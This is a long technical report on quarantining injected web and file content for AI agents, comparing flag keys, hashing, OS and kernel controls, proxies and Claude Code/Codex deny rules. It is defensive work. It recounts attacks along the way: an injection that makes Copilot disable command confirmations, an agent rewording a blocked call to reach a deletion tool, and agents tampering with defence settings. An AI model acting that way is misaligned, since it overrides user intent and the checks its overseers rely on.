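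Refusing all edits is the easiest policy to implement and test, and it preserves the file as evidence. It suits a page like vendor.md, which the agent can usually do without. It works less well for a shared file that people need to keep up to date, since an attacker could block updates by getting tainted text into the file.

Of the three, only full replacement can make the path usable again. Trusted code must discard all the old text and write new contents from a clean source, such as a backup made before the tainted write or a version the user typed. It should replace the text and the label in one step so that no program can read the old text under the new label. If a contaminated agent composes the replacement, the new file is still tainted, even if it shares no words with the old one.

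Edits that keep the flag are useful when the agent only needs to add something, such as an entry in a log. The agent cannot see the file, but ordinary code can check that it still has the right format and report a fixed result. This policy does not help if the next step requires the model to read the file.

Some files need protection from edits even when they are clean. Dongol describes a vulnerability in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, whose agent mode asked the user before running terminal commands but could edit project files freely. One of those files held a setting that could turn off these confirmations. An instruction hidden in source code could make the agent change the setting and then run a command without asking. Zha and Wang would prevent this by sealing such files so that the agent cannot write to them while it is running. A quarantine's list of flags needs the same protection.

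### Refusing the read or reducing the agent's powers

Zha and Wang choose where to intervene according to the type of material. They protect fixed configuration when the agent tries to write it, and ordinary working files when the agent tries to read them back. New memories go into a separate store and enter trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source, with limits on their scope, authority and lifetime. When the agent has to read outside material, they reduce the agent's powers afterwards.

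When a page is already flagged as hostile, refusing the read usually limits the agent's work less than allowing the read with reduced powers. If the runtime blocks vendor.md, the purchasing agent can still place the order using details from elsewhere. If the agent reads the file with reduced powers, it can describe the page but can no longer place the order.

Dongol's results show the same trade-off. In his model, integrity was protected for any plan if all tools an injection might call were removed at the first untrusted read and no later input restored them. But in a banking task where the agent had to read a bill and then pay it, removing those tools also blocked the legitimate payment. Restricting payments to known billers allowed the payment and stopped transfers to strangers, though an attacker could still make the agent pay a known biller twice.

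A runtime that reduces an agent's powers should do so before it delivers any flagged text. Dongol found that an agent that locked its tools only after reading an attacker's email and a secret could send the secret before the lock took effect.

### Blocking by default or asking a person

A refusal can leave the user's task unfinished, so a builder may prefer to ask for permission. Dongol modelled two kinds of approval and found that approving a tool did not protect the agent, because an injection could use the permission for its own call. Approving one exact call did protect it, assuming the injection could not keep the model repeating refused calls forever.

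Asking the user "May the agent read vendor.md?" has the same weakness as asking them to approve a tool. They cannot predict what the model will do after reading the page, and a yes permits all of it. "Send an order for 40 units to this address?" is a better question because the user can compare each detail with what they wanted. A sensible default is to refuse the exposed read without asking, and to ask only about specific actions, and only when the task cannot continue otherwise.

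Asking the model to try again is a weaker alternative. Ouyang and Hou tested a version that removed untrusted passages from the context and asked the model to propose another action. This blocked the attack in all six banking cases, but the model kept repeating the attacker's instruction, averaging more than five refused calls per case. Replacing the attacker's values with ones from a trusted bill gave the same protection with far fewer refusals, and the agent completed five of the six tasks instead of four. The test harness supplied the trusted bill data, which a real system would have to obtain and label itself.

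### Who may clear a flag

Under Zha and Wang's rule, a model can never clear taint. Only procedures outside the model can, such as fixed validation code, signature checks or explicit approval by a person. These provide different kinds of evidence. For example, a valid signature proves who produced a file, but not that its text is harmless.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains why a contaminated model cannot judge whether a source is safe. The paper presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A program can deliberately remove an untrusted label, which the paper calls endorsement, but the endorsed value can never be more trusted than the context in which the endorsement ran. If the purchasing agent reads vendor.md and concludes that it is safe, the attacker's text may have produced that conclusion, so the conclusion is tainted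 too.

This protection fails if an earlier step has cleared the attacker's text by mistake. Code generated from that text would then run as trusted and could clear other material. Garby and colleagues propose marking each endorsed value and refusing to endorse it, or anything derived from it, a second time. They also stop generated code from using the unrestricted form of endorsement. They have not yet proved exactly what this scheme guarantees.

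A safer way to clear information is to limit what it can express. If trusted code accepts only one of eight fixed categories from a page, the attacker can influence at most three bits of the result. This doesn't work for an account number, which could be almost anything. For such values, Garby and colleagues rely on the user's delegation. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has authorised it to use that file's payment details. Their agent decides which values to endorse when it writes its plan, before it reads any untrusted data.

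Delegation affects how much the agent can do. On 48 runs of banking tasks without attacks, the agent completed 36 with one model and 31 with another when endorsement was available, and 30 and 26 when it was not. The uncertainty is large, but three of the 16 tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which it cannot do if nobody may clear them. With endorsement available, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs across three models.

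Someone who knows that a scanner has flagged the file might not delegate the same way. The user's 10:20 request for an order doesn't show that they would still trust vendor.md if they knew about the flag. The runtime should tell them about it before treating the request as permission to use anything in the file.

Some researchers let a model make the decision. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares an agent's proposed output with protected records and decides whether to release it. *GIF* (2026) evaluates a model in a similar role because untrusted content may be harmless data that the task needs. A model can recognise a paraphrase or an innocent use that fixed code would miss. But the first system judges whether an output reveals too much private information, whereas a model deciding whether to clear a hostile page would have to read text written to mislead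 it.

Ouyang and Hou acknowledge a related risk in one version of their system, which uses a model to score how much each source influenced a new memory. An attacker who manipulates that model into giving every source a low score can make the memory appear trusted. *SafeFlow* (2026) compromises by letting a model's explanation point to relevant evidence but not authorise a release by itself.

Clearing a flag should release as little material as possible. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows a single release tied to one agent, destination, piece of data and version of the source. It was built to control where data goes and does not claim to stop untrusted text from steering the agent, but a quarantine could use the same kind of release. A user could approve the supplier's phone number for one order while vendor.md stayed blocked. If the page later changed, the approval would no longer apply.

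## Attaching the flag to files, records and copies

A runtime can block a later read only if it can identify the flagged material when the agent requests it again. By 10:20 the text of vendor.md may be under another file name, inside a zip archive or at a different web address. Whether the flag still covers the text depends on what the runtime attached the flag to.

### What a runtime can tie a flag to

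The simplest key for the flag is the file's path, meaning its folder and name. The agent's request usually contains the path, so the runtime can refuse the request without opening the file. But a path identifies a location, so the flag won't follow text that moves elsewhere.

Operating systems also give each file an internal number, which Unix systems call an inode number. A file keeps its number when someone renames it on the same disk, but a copy gets a new one. Many text editors save by writing a new file and replacing the old one with it, so an ordinary edit can separate a file from a flag attached to its number.

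A runtime can flag a web page by its URL, much as it flags a file by its path. This stops the agent from fetching the page from that address again, but does not affect a saved copy unless the runtime recorded where the copy came from. The runtime can flag an entry in a memory store or database by its record identifier in the same way.

A runtime can also identify flagged material by a hash of its content, a short code computed from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash wherever they are, but one extra space changes it. To tolerate small edits, the runtime can hash many short stretches of the text, called windows, and look for matching hashes in other material.

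Finally, the flag can apply to an origin, such as the supplier's domain. It then covers pages that no scanner has checked yet, but a copy keeps its origin label only if the software that made the copy copies the label too.

Each row of the table shows whether a runtime that had only that key would still recognise the material after each change. For copies, archives and paraphrases, this means recognising the new object. The row for record identifiers assumes that the agent saved the page as a memory record.

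| Key | Renamed | Copied | Reformatted | Downloaded again | Archived | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | No | No | Yes | Only if saved at the same path | No | No |
| File number on disk | Yes, on the same disk | No | Depends on how the editor saves | Usually not | No | No |
| URL | No | No | No | Yes, from the same address | No | No |
| Record identifier | Yes | No | Yes, if the store updates it in place | No | Only if the export keeps identifiers | No |
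| Hash of whole content | Yes | Yes | No | Only if every byte is the same | Once unpacked | No |
| Hashes of text windows | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Where the wording is unchanged | Once unpacked | Only phrases kept word for word |
| Origin label | If the label stays with the file | If the copying program passes it on | If the editor keeps it | Yes, from the same origin | If the archiver and unpacker both pass it on | If the runtime labels what the model writes |

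A runtime that stores both a hash and a path or URL for vendor.md can recognise the file after it is edited in place, because the path or URL stays the same, and after it is renamed or copied unchanged, because the hash stays the same. Neither identifier matches a paraphrase such as the 09:50 summary, so the summary needs an origin label.

### How AGATE recognises copied text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that uses several of these keys together. The gate checks tool calls as the runtime dispatches them, using fixed code instead of a language model. It checks whether someone authorised the call and, separately, whether the call carries material from a registered source.

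When the agent reads a file, fetches a page or receives a command's output, AGATE registers the source. It records the path, normalises the text and stores hashes of 12-character windows. It also records the source's origin as "domain" for sources the operator has declared, "session-external" for other incoming material (including files that existed before the session), or "agent-written" for what the agent produces.

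When the agent later proposes a call that crosses a protected boundary, such as sending a message, AGATE compares the parts of the call that would carry material across, such as the message text, with the stored paths and windows. The operator's policy then determines whether material from that source may go to that destination. AGATE thus mainly looks for registered text as it leaves, but a quarantine could use the same store of hashes to look for flagged text as it comes in.

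In the tested version, that store holds up to 4,000 paths, 8,000 exact values and 20,000 windows, with at most 512 windows from each registration. About 40 long sources are enough to reach the window limit, after which new windows displace the oldest, even if those were looked up recently. If the purchasing agent read a few dozen long files after the supplier's page, AGATE might no longer hold the page's windows. Even while they remain, part of a long page goes unrecorded, because 512 windows of 12 characters cover at most 6,144 characters.

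The design addresses the displacement by dividing the store into pinned and observed entries. Pinned entries are paths the operator declares protected, and they stay until the operator changes them. Observed entries come from what the agent reads. Each source gets a share of the space, and its new entries displace its own old ones first, so a source that produces a lot of text cannot push out entries from the others. The design also decodes some common encodings before comparing text.

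Zhang and colleagues do not show that the pinned tier, the fair shares or the decoding was active in their tests, although protected paths did remain in force through a separate policy list. A quarantine would need to pin a flagged source's windows as well as its path. If it pinned only the path, a renamed copy of vendor.md would become readable once the windows were gone.

### What the tests of AGATE found

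The main tests used 63 scenarios with invented data and harmless stand-ins for real tools. Twelve involved business actions such as refunds and mailbox maintenance. The agent made the call under study in all 12 on the agent runtime OpenCode, where AGATE could only record its findings, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls.

That gap is weak evidence that blocking worked. The two platforms differ, and in those rounds an instruction carrying the scenarios' content reached the agent on OpenCode but not on DeepSeek Harness. Some calls may be missing because the agent never encountered the attack.

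One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness suggests that an agent can get past a text match just by rewording its request after a refusal. The user had asked the agent to clean up a mailbox, and to delete messages permanently only if a standing approval existed. A memory file contained a forged approval. AGATE refused a call because its content matched a registered source, and the agent then rewrote the parameters. A later call no longer matched and reached the stand-in deletion tool. The other call was a legitimate message to the right recipient.

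AGATE also blocked legitimate operations. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 benign file-processing scenarios, and AGATE issued eight denials across six of them. Five denials blocked legitimate reuse of a file's content. One followed AGATE's configuration, because the transfer did break the operator's rule. The other two happened during reads, when AGATE treated two different files as the same one because it compared their names without their folders. A flag on the name vendor.md would cause the same error in a workspace where every supplier's folder contains a vendor.md.

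The figure of six in eleven counts scenarios with a refusal rather than failed tasks, since an agent can sometimes finish another way. Four other everyday tasks, including read-only Git operations, produced no false denials. One cause of false denials was easy to remove. AGATE had been scanning the description that an agent attaches to a shell command, which often repeats what the agent has just read. Scanning only the parts that pass material on eliminated four false denials.

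### How loose the match should be

A window match needs 12 unchanged characters in a row, or roughly two English words. If vendor.md contains "free delivery" (13 characters) and the runtime blocks any file that shares a single window with it, the agent may be unable to read an honest competitor's price list that contains the same phrase. Requiring 50 shared windows, or using windows of 100 characters, lets the price list through, but also lets through a short instruction copied from vendor.md or a version of the page with a word changed in every sentence.

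Normalising the text, so that the runtime ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation, has the same effect as shortening the windows. The runtime detects more altered copies but also matches more unrelated passages.

Better tuning can reduce these errors, but attacks and legitimate work sometimes produce the same match. When an agent copies a bank account number from a supplier's page into an order, the text matches whether the account belongs to the supplier or to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, noting that similar content is evidence of where something came from, not of what the user intended.

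A runtime can instead vary its response with the strength of the match. An identical hash justifies refusing the read. A few shared windows might justify only treating the new material as tainted, so the agent can still read it with reduced powers. The runtime could also ignore windows that appear in documents the user wrote, since a phrase the company uses in every order is weak evidence that a file came from vendor.md.

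### Marks that travel with the file

Windows and macOS have long attached flags to downloaded files. When a browser on Windows saves a file from the internet, it also writes a flag called the Mark of the Web. This is a short text named Zone.Identifier, which NTFS, the usual Windows file system, stores in a separate stream beside the file's main content. The text includes a number for the zone the file came from, where 3 means the internet. On macOS, the downloading application sets an extended attribute called com.apple.quarantine, which is metadata that the file system keeps with the file. Renaming the file affects neither flag. A copy loses the Windows flag if it is saved to a disk format without such streams, as on many USB sticks.

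Only some programs act on these flags. Windows SmartScreen can warn the user before a flagged program runs, and Microsoft Office opens flagged documents in a restricted, read-only view. On macOS, Gatekeeper checks a flagged application before its first launch. Programs that only read a flagged file still get its full contents, because the designers were guarding against files that run code. An agent's file-reading tool can therefore open a flagged text file without any warning.

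An agent runtime could check for these marks itself and treat them as evidence that a file came from outside. A missing mark would not be evidence that a file originated locally, because agents often download files with command-line tools, which generally do not set marks.

A mark can also disappear when a program makes new files from a marked one. NIST's *CVE-2025-0411 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a fault in 7-Zip, a widely used archiver. When a user extracted files from a crafted archive that carried the Mark of the Web, 7-Zip did not pass the mark to the extracted files. An attacker could use this to run code with the user's permissions if the user opened a malicious file or visited a malicious page. On 6 February 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

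The archive had a correct mark throughout, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. Agents create files with archivers, format converters and scripts they write as they work. None of these programs will pass on a runtime's label unless someone builds that in. A runtime would do better to track which files a command creates and give them the strictest label among the files the command could read.

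### Quarantine at the supplier's end

Package registries flag material before it reaches the user. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public source of Python libraries. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how an administrator can hide a suspect project from the index that installers consult. The owner can't change a quarantined project, and only an administrator can lift the quarantine. PyPI also has a weaker measure called yanking, which still lets users install a release if they request its exact version.

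*PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025) turned PyPI's practice into a standard for Python package indexes. Its sample response for a quarantined project lists version numbers but no download links. The current rules in PyPA's *Project Status Markers* forbid an index from offering any of the project's files, and they allow but do not require installers to show a warning. An installer that ignores the status still cannot get the files from that index. With the Mark of the Web, by contrast, the file is already on the user's disk, so every program has to check for the mark and act on it.

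PyPI chose to quarantine whole projects instead of single releases. It accepted that one malicious new release would disrupt users of an established package, and judged such cases rare. Between August and late December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one.

Attackers later put malicious releases into two established packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the releases stole credentials on installation. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. For telnyx, reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered the quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

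The quarantine could not recall those downloads, and it has no direct effect on mirrors, the servers that keep their own copies of PyPI's packages. *Project Quarantine* includes no measures for mirrors. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on mirrors and explained that some mirroring tools, such as Bandersnatch, may not copy a deletion. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that mirrors received no formal notice when PyPI removed a package.

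*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on six mirrors, with over 200,000 downloads in total. The package total matches the sum of the six mirrors' counts, so it probably includes the same packages several times. Tencent's mirror held 1,225, while Huawei's held two and Aliyun's held one. This suggests that operators can keep their mirrors nearly free of such packages if they take care.

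A mirror can keep a copy of a malicious package even after detecting that the source has removed it. *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*, a request on GitHub, describes a malicious package that an operator's mirror copied on 6 March. By 7 March Bandersnatch had detected that PyPI no longer had the package, but the local copy stayed until staff deleted it by hand on 18 March. Bandersnatch's documentation lists mirroring and deletion as separate commands.

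These accounts concern packages that PyPI had deleted rather than quarantined, and the research counts predate PyPI's machine-readable quarantine flags. PyPI (2025) now includes each project's status in the data that mirrors and installers retrieve, so a mirror could hide quarantined projects automatically if its operator configures it to.

Copies also remain on users' own machines. PyPA's *Package index mirrors and caches* explains that pip, the standard Python installer, keeps local copies to speed up later installations. After the LiteLLM attack, the security company Integrity360 advised users in *When security scanners become the weapon* to empty these caches so that pip would not reinstall the malicious file.

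The purchasing agent's workspace is a cache in the same sense. If the supplier took its page down at 10:00, vendor.md would still be in the workspace at 10:20. A company with many agents could send all their web requests through one internal service that withholds flagged pages, which would give it a quarantine like PyPI's. Each runtime would still have to compare its saved files with the service's list of flagged pages.

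### Material without a flag

Under the Python standard, a project with no status marker counts as active. Participants in the *PEP 792* discussion pointed out that "not quarantined" does not mean safe, and that installers should treat every project on an index without status markers as active. A public registry that quarantined unmarked projects by default would have to withhold most of its packages.

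A file may have no flag because a scanner found nothing, because no scanner checked it, because a program dropped the flag while making a copy, or because the entry aged out of a full store. A runtime that returns "no flag" in all these cases will treat a lost flag as a clean result.

The runtime should record "cleared" separately from "unknown", and treat unknown material as if it came from outside. AGATE similarly registers older files as session-external. This default is restrictive at first, because every file in the user's folder is unknown when the agent starts work. Trusted code can reduce the problem by recording the hashes of files the user vouches for, before the agent can change them.

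Waiting is another way to handle new material. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. That would have kept out the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx. The method relies on other people finding the problem during the wait, but perhaps nobody else will ever look at a page that a supplier prepared for one customer.

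### A changed page at an old address

A flag on the URL still blocks the supplier's page after the supplier removes the hostile text. If the attacker changes only the date on the hostile page, its hash changes, and a flag on the old hash lets the page through. Neither the URL nor the hash is right on its own, and the better choice depends on whether the runtime is blocking or permitting.

The runtime should block broadly. It can refuse a page if its address, its hash or enough of its windows match a flagged source, and keep new text at a flagged address blocked until trusted code or a person has reviewed it. Permission should cover only the approved version, which the runtime can enforce by storing that text's hash. PyPI similarly recommends that programmers record a hash for every package they install and refer to code on GitHub by its commit identifier instead of a tag, because someone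 can later point a tag at different code.

Websites can also send different text to different visitors, so the agent may not receive the page a scanner approved. The runtime therefore has to compute the hash from the bytes it is about to pass to the model.

### Keeping the agent out of the flag store

An agent can often remove flags stored on the file itself, because it often runs under the user's account, which can normally remove the Mark of the Web or the macOS attribute from the user's own files. A separate store is safer if the operating system stops the agent's account from writing to it. The runtime can let the agent's tools add flags but not remove them. Adding flags also needs some limit, because an attacker could persuade the agent to flag files that the user needs.

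An attacker can lead agents to tamper with such protections. Zhang and colleagues labelled the type of harm in 77 attack sequences, 11 of which involved a defence's own settings or records. Without AGATE, agents carried out eight of those 11 on at least one of two platforms. The attacks were selected partly because they had already worked, so that proportion is probably too high for attacks in general.

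AGATE keeps its records outside the agent's workspace and relies on the host's access controls to protect them. The researchers' test of this protection was inconclusive because it targeted a default location that the installation did not use. AGATE blocked an edit to a separate marker file, but its rule did not stop one form of deletion.

The runtime also needs a rule for when it can't reach the store. On DeepSeek Harness, AGATE refused a call when its check failed, while another configuration let tools on an approved list proceed. A quarantine should refuse exposed reads when the store is unreachable. Otherwise anyone who could crash the lookup or delete the store could in effect clear every flag.

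The reason stored with a flag can also expose an agent to flagged text. The Python standard, for example, lets an index publish a free-text explanation beside a project's status. If a scanner filled such a field with a quotation from vendor.md, an error message that repeated the field would show the agent the quoted text. A fixed code such as "source blocked" avoids this, and people who need the details can read them in a log that the agent cannot open.

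## Placing the check where every read passes it

The runtime can check vendor.md against its store of flags only if the read passes through the code that does the checking, which depends largely on which program opens the file. The agent's file-reading tool usually opens it inside the runtime, which can check the path first. But a shell command starts a separate program, and the runtime receives only what that program prints.

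### The routes into the context

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists repositories, pull requests, version histories, instruction files and replies from tool servers as places where attackers plant text for coding agents. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, adds extensions, text from other agents and work that starts when nobody is present.

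Some of this text arrives without a request from the model. The runtime loads start-up files before the model produces anything, and a scheduled task may begin with text that an earlier session saved. Other requests, such as a folder search, don't name the file they read. An external tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent, may read files that the runtime cannot observe. A sub-agent, which the main agent starts to do part of a job, reads material in its own context and passes back an answer. Git, a version-control program, keeps old versions of a file in compressed form under other names, so a committed copy of vendor.md remains in Git after someone deletes the file.

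A builder can put a check in four places. A tool-call hook is a program that the runtime runs before a tool call. A filter in the retrieval or memory layer removes flagged records from search results. An operating-system control acts when a process tries to open a file. A network proxy relays web traffic and can refuse an address. The table shows whether each check could stop a read of flagged material that it recognises.

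| Route | Tool-call hook | Retrieval or memory layer | Operating-system control | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool | Yes | No | If it covers the runtime's own process | No |
| Search across a folder | Only by excluding flagged files or filtering the results | No | If it covers the runtime's own process | No |
| Shell command | If it interprets the command correctly | No | Yes | Downloads only |
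| Script the agent wrote | Rarely, as the call may show only the script's name | No | Yes | Downloads only |
| Tool server on the same machine | Only from the call's arguments | No | If the server runs inside the boundary | Downloads only |
| Tool server elsewhere | Only from the call's arguments | No | No | Only by blocking the server |
| Retrieval index or memory store | No, as the call shows only the query | Yes | Only by blocking the whole store | Only by blocking a remote store |
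| Start-up file | No, as there is no tool call | No | If it covers the runtime's own process | No |
| Scheduled task | Only its tool calls | Only its searches of the store | If it covers the task's process | Downloads only |
| Sub-agent | If the hook also runs for its calls | Only its searches of the store | If it covers the sub-agent's process | Downloads only |
| Cached copy | If the flag covers the copy | If the layer manages the cache | If the flag covers the copy's path | No, as there is no new download |
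| Version history | If it interprets the command correctly | No | Only by blocking the stored history | Downloads only |

No single check covers every route an agent can use to read flagged material. An operating-system control covers the most routes, but only if its boundary includes the runtime and the tool servers it starts.

### Checking each tool call

Claude Code lets users add hooks. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a hook can deny a call, prompt the user for approval, or let the call proceed without a prompt. A deny rule still applies when a hook approves the call, so a faulty hook cannot unblock a file that a rule has blocked.

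A hook can use more information about the agent's purpose than the other checks. It receives the tool's name and arguments, and a runtime could also give it the user's request, the flag's reason code and the state of the context. The hook could then apply the full rule for exposed reads, for example by allowing the agent to read vendor.md once the runtime has turned off ordering and email. A basic hook is a short program that adds only a small delay to each call.

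Shell commands are harder to check. A command can refer to a file through a variable or a wildcard without containing the file's name, so the hook has to predict what the shell will do. Anthropic warns that rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. Joshi's rule is to approve a command automatically only if the harness can interpret it exactly. He found that his own harness didn't meet this standard, one of its 14 failures on a 30-item checklist that he wrote and applied himself. A quarantine should likewise assume that a command it cannot interpret might read flagged material.

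Scripts cause a more basic problem because a hook sees only the declared call, as *Kairos* and NVIDIA point out. A hook could scan the script's text first, but the script may not determine which files to open until it runs.

### Filtering retrieval

The retrieval layer has the best information about records because it can look up a record's identifier, author and current status, whereas a hook receives only the agent's query. In trials by Shen and colleagues, filtering at this layer removed every unsafe choice and required one extra search condition.

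The filter covers only reads that go through it. If the store is a database file in the workspace, an agent with a shell can open the file directly and read the flagged records. The operating system should therefore let only the memory service open that file. It cannot restrict access to individual records, because it controls access to the database as a whole.

### Blocking reads in the operating system

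Every local process opens files through the kernel, so a check there also covers scripts and the programs they start. The kernel receives the identity of the process and the path, but nothing about the user's request or the purpose of the read. If the main model's tools and an isolated reader run in the same process, the kernel cannot allow one to read vendor.md and refuse the other. A builder who wants to treat them differently has to run them as separate processes.

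NVIDIA's guidance relies on operating-system controls, but following it would not quarantine vendor.md. Its mandatory controls restrict network connections and writes. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but would let the agent read and write freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files. The supplier's page, vendor.md, is in the workspace, so the operator would have to add a rule specifically for that file.

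Where a check is enforced matters as much as the rule it enforces. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start, but the built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it. NVIDIA recommends putting the entire development environment inside the sandbox, including hooks and tool servers. Anthropic describes a similar option for users who want a single boundary, in which Claude Code itself runs in a container or virtual machine.

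### ActPlane

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a kernel control that also tracks earlier events. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. A privileged process loads the rules before the agent starts and labels the agent's process. ActPlane's code then runs whenever a process in the agent's family opens, reads, writes or deletes a file, starts another program, or connects to the network.

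In ActPlane, processes, files and network addresses can carry labels. A process that reads a labelled file acquires the file's labels and passes them on to anything it writes or starts. If a rule forbids sending data from a file of passwords over the network, ActPlane can refuse a connection by any process carrying that file's label. It stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number, so combining two sets takes a single operation.

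A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process afterwards, and `notify` lets the operation proceed but sends the agent a message. A quarantine needs `block`, the only one that prevents the read. One `block` rule on vendor.md could cover the file tool, the shell and any script, since they all belong to the agent's family of processes.

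Agents can add rules for themselves while they work, but they cannot weaken rules loaded before they started. This suits a quarantine, where an outside process should control the flags.

To test ActPlane, the researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as a rule to run tests before saving a change to version control. For each rule, a coding agent generated two action sequences that complied and three that broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that appeared harmless. The tested agent could continue for up to five more steps, and a language model judged whether the outcome complied with the rule.

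| Check | Correct outcomes in 190 sequences |
|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with explanations | 75.8% |

On direct violations, all the systems performed about equally well. When the forbidden action was in a harmless-looking file, the three tool-level checks almost never produced the correct outcome. Overall, ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of violations, compared with 34 to 40 per cent for the tool-level checks. These results support NVIDIA's point about programs that an agent starts indirectly. However, Zheng and colleagues designed the test to include such cases, so the overall gap depends on how many they included.

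Most of ActPlane's mistakes came from its rules, which an agent had translated from ordinary English. It interfered with 18 of 76 compliant sequences, nearly always because the rule was too broad. It also failed to resolve 28 violations. Revising the rules fixed 26 of these, but the researchers tested the new rules on the same sequences that had guided the revision.

The results give little direct evidence about blocking reads. When the researchers translated all 607 enforceable rules in their collection, 60 per cent of the clauses concerned running programs and 37 per cent concerned writing files. A rule for vendor.md would be simpler than most of these because a scanner has already identified the file and nobody has to interpret a sentence.

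The delay was modest. With 32 rules loaded and none triggered, replaying an agent's tool calls took 1.9 per cent longer and building the Linux kernel took 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4 per cent. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, which hardly matters beside a model call that takes several seconds.

ActPlane can hold only 128 rules at once, so a runtime that wrote one for each flagged file would soon run out. Because rules accept path patterns, the runtime could instead move flagged files into one folder and block that folder. ActPlane does not inspect file contents, so it would not detect an unflagged copy of vendor.md that existed before the rule.

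Labels also accumulate until they restrict too much work. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear them, but in a quarantine, only trusted code should be able to do this.

### Network proxies and tool servers

A network proxy can stop the agent from downloading the supplier's page again, even if the request comes from a script. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional proxy for Codex that allows or denies listed domains. The proxy only filters network access that commands already have, so it does nothing if that access is off.

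Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy normally receives the name of the site but not the page. To block one page, it must either decrypt the traffic or block the whole site, which on a large shared platform would also block many unrelated pages. A proxy that blocks the supplier's domain also lets through extracts of the page in search results, because those come from the search engine's address.

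Reads by remote tool servers are even harder to check. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that an agent's software has to trust a written description of what each tool does. Their example is a tool that claims only to write a file but also reports the file's size to a metrics service. If an agent asked a similar server for supplier details, the server could open a copy of vendor.md without any sign that it had done so.

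Adam and colleagues propose that tool developers put a small sandbox around each operation that reads, writes or connects. The agent's software would send a policy with every call, and a runtime could include its flagged paths in that policy. Automated analysis of the tool server's code would check that the developer had used the sandboxes properly, and the server would have to prove that it was running the analysed code. The method needs developers' cooperation, and Adam and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with one real server. Until a server offers such controls, the runtime should treat that server's replies as material of unknown origin.

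### Deny rules in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both let users deny reads. Their documented limits show how much a rule's effect depends on which program does the reading.

| Control | Documentation | Reads it covers | Reads it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `Read` deny rule | Anthropic, May 2026 | Built-in file tools, with search tools on a best-effort basis; files the user mentions or shares from a connected editor; file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell | Scripts and other programs that open files themselves |
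| Claude Code sandbox | Anthropic, October 2026 | Shell commands and the processes they start | Built-in file and web tools, tool servers and hooks |
| Codex permission profile | OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Local commands that Codex runs | Tools from separate servers, according to Bolin; the whole profile can lapse if older sandbox settings are present |

When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it also enforces `Read` deny rules, so one rule can stop both the file tool and a script. An entry in the sandbox's own `denyRead` list doesn't stop the file tool. An operator who wants to block vendor.md should write the `Read` rule and turn the sandbox on.

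The rule can match too many files or too few, depending on how it is written. `Read(vendor.md)` denies reads of every file with that name in the current folder or below it, including pages from other suppliers. A path that begins with a single slash starts from the project folder, so a user who expects it to start from the root of the disk may write a rule that matches nothing.

The sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the operator changes a setting. On Windows, commands run unsandboxed except inside WSL2, a Linux environment. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves this second attempt. Operators can turn off these retries. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on even if the user had turned them off,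 but the user's refusal now takes priority.

An organisation may want to stop its users from reopening a quarantined file. The University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, advises administrators to use a centrally managed deny rule, which users cannot override. By contrast, users can widen the sandbox's read permissions by adding their own entries.

OpenAI describes Codex filesystem profiles that deny reads by exact path or by pattern. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex ignores these profiles if it finds certain older sandbox settings, unless an administrator has restricted which profiles users may choose. A user could therefore have a correct rule that Codex doesn't apply.

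Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration, although the documentation said otherwise. That finding is older than the documentation in the table, so it doesn't show how later versions behave. An operator can test the installed version by placing a harmless marked file behind the rule and asking Codex to read it by several routes.

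### Missing and late checks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied faults in the code that is supposed to enforce such limits. They collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. OpenClaw was the only runtime in the evaluation, so the counts don't show how common these faults are elsewhere. Several of the classes would let an agent read a flagged file:

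| Class of fault | Advisories | How it could expose a flagged file | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | A request reaches the read without passing the check | Check inside every operation that reads |
| Path traversal | 31 | A path leads somewhere the check did not expect | Work out the final path before checking |
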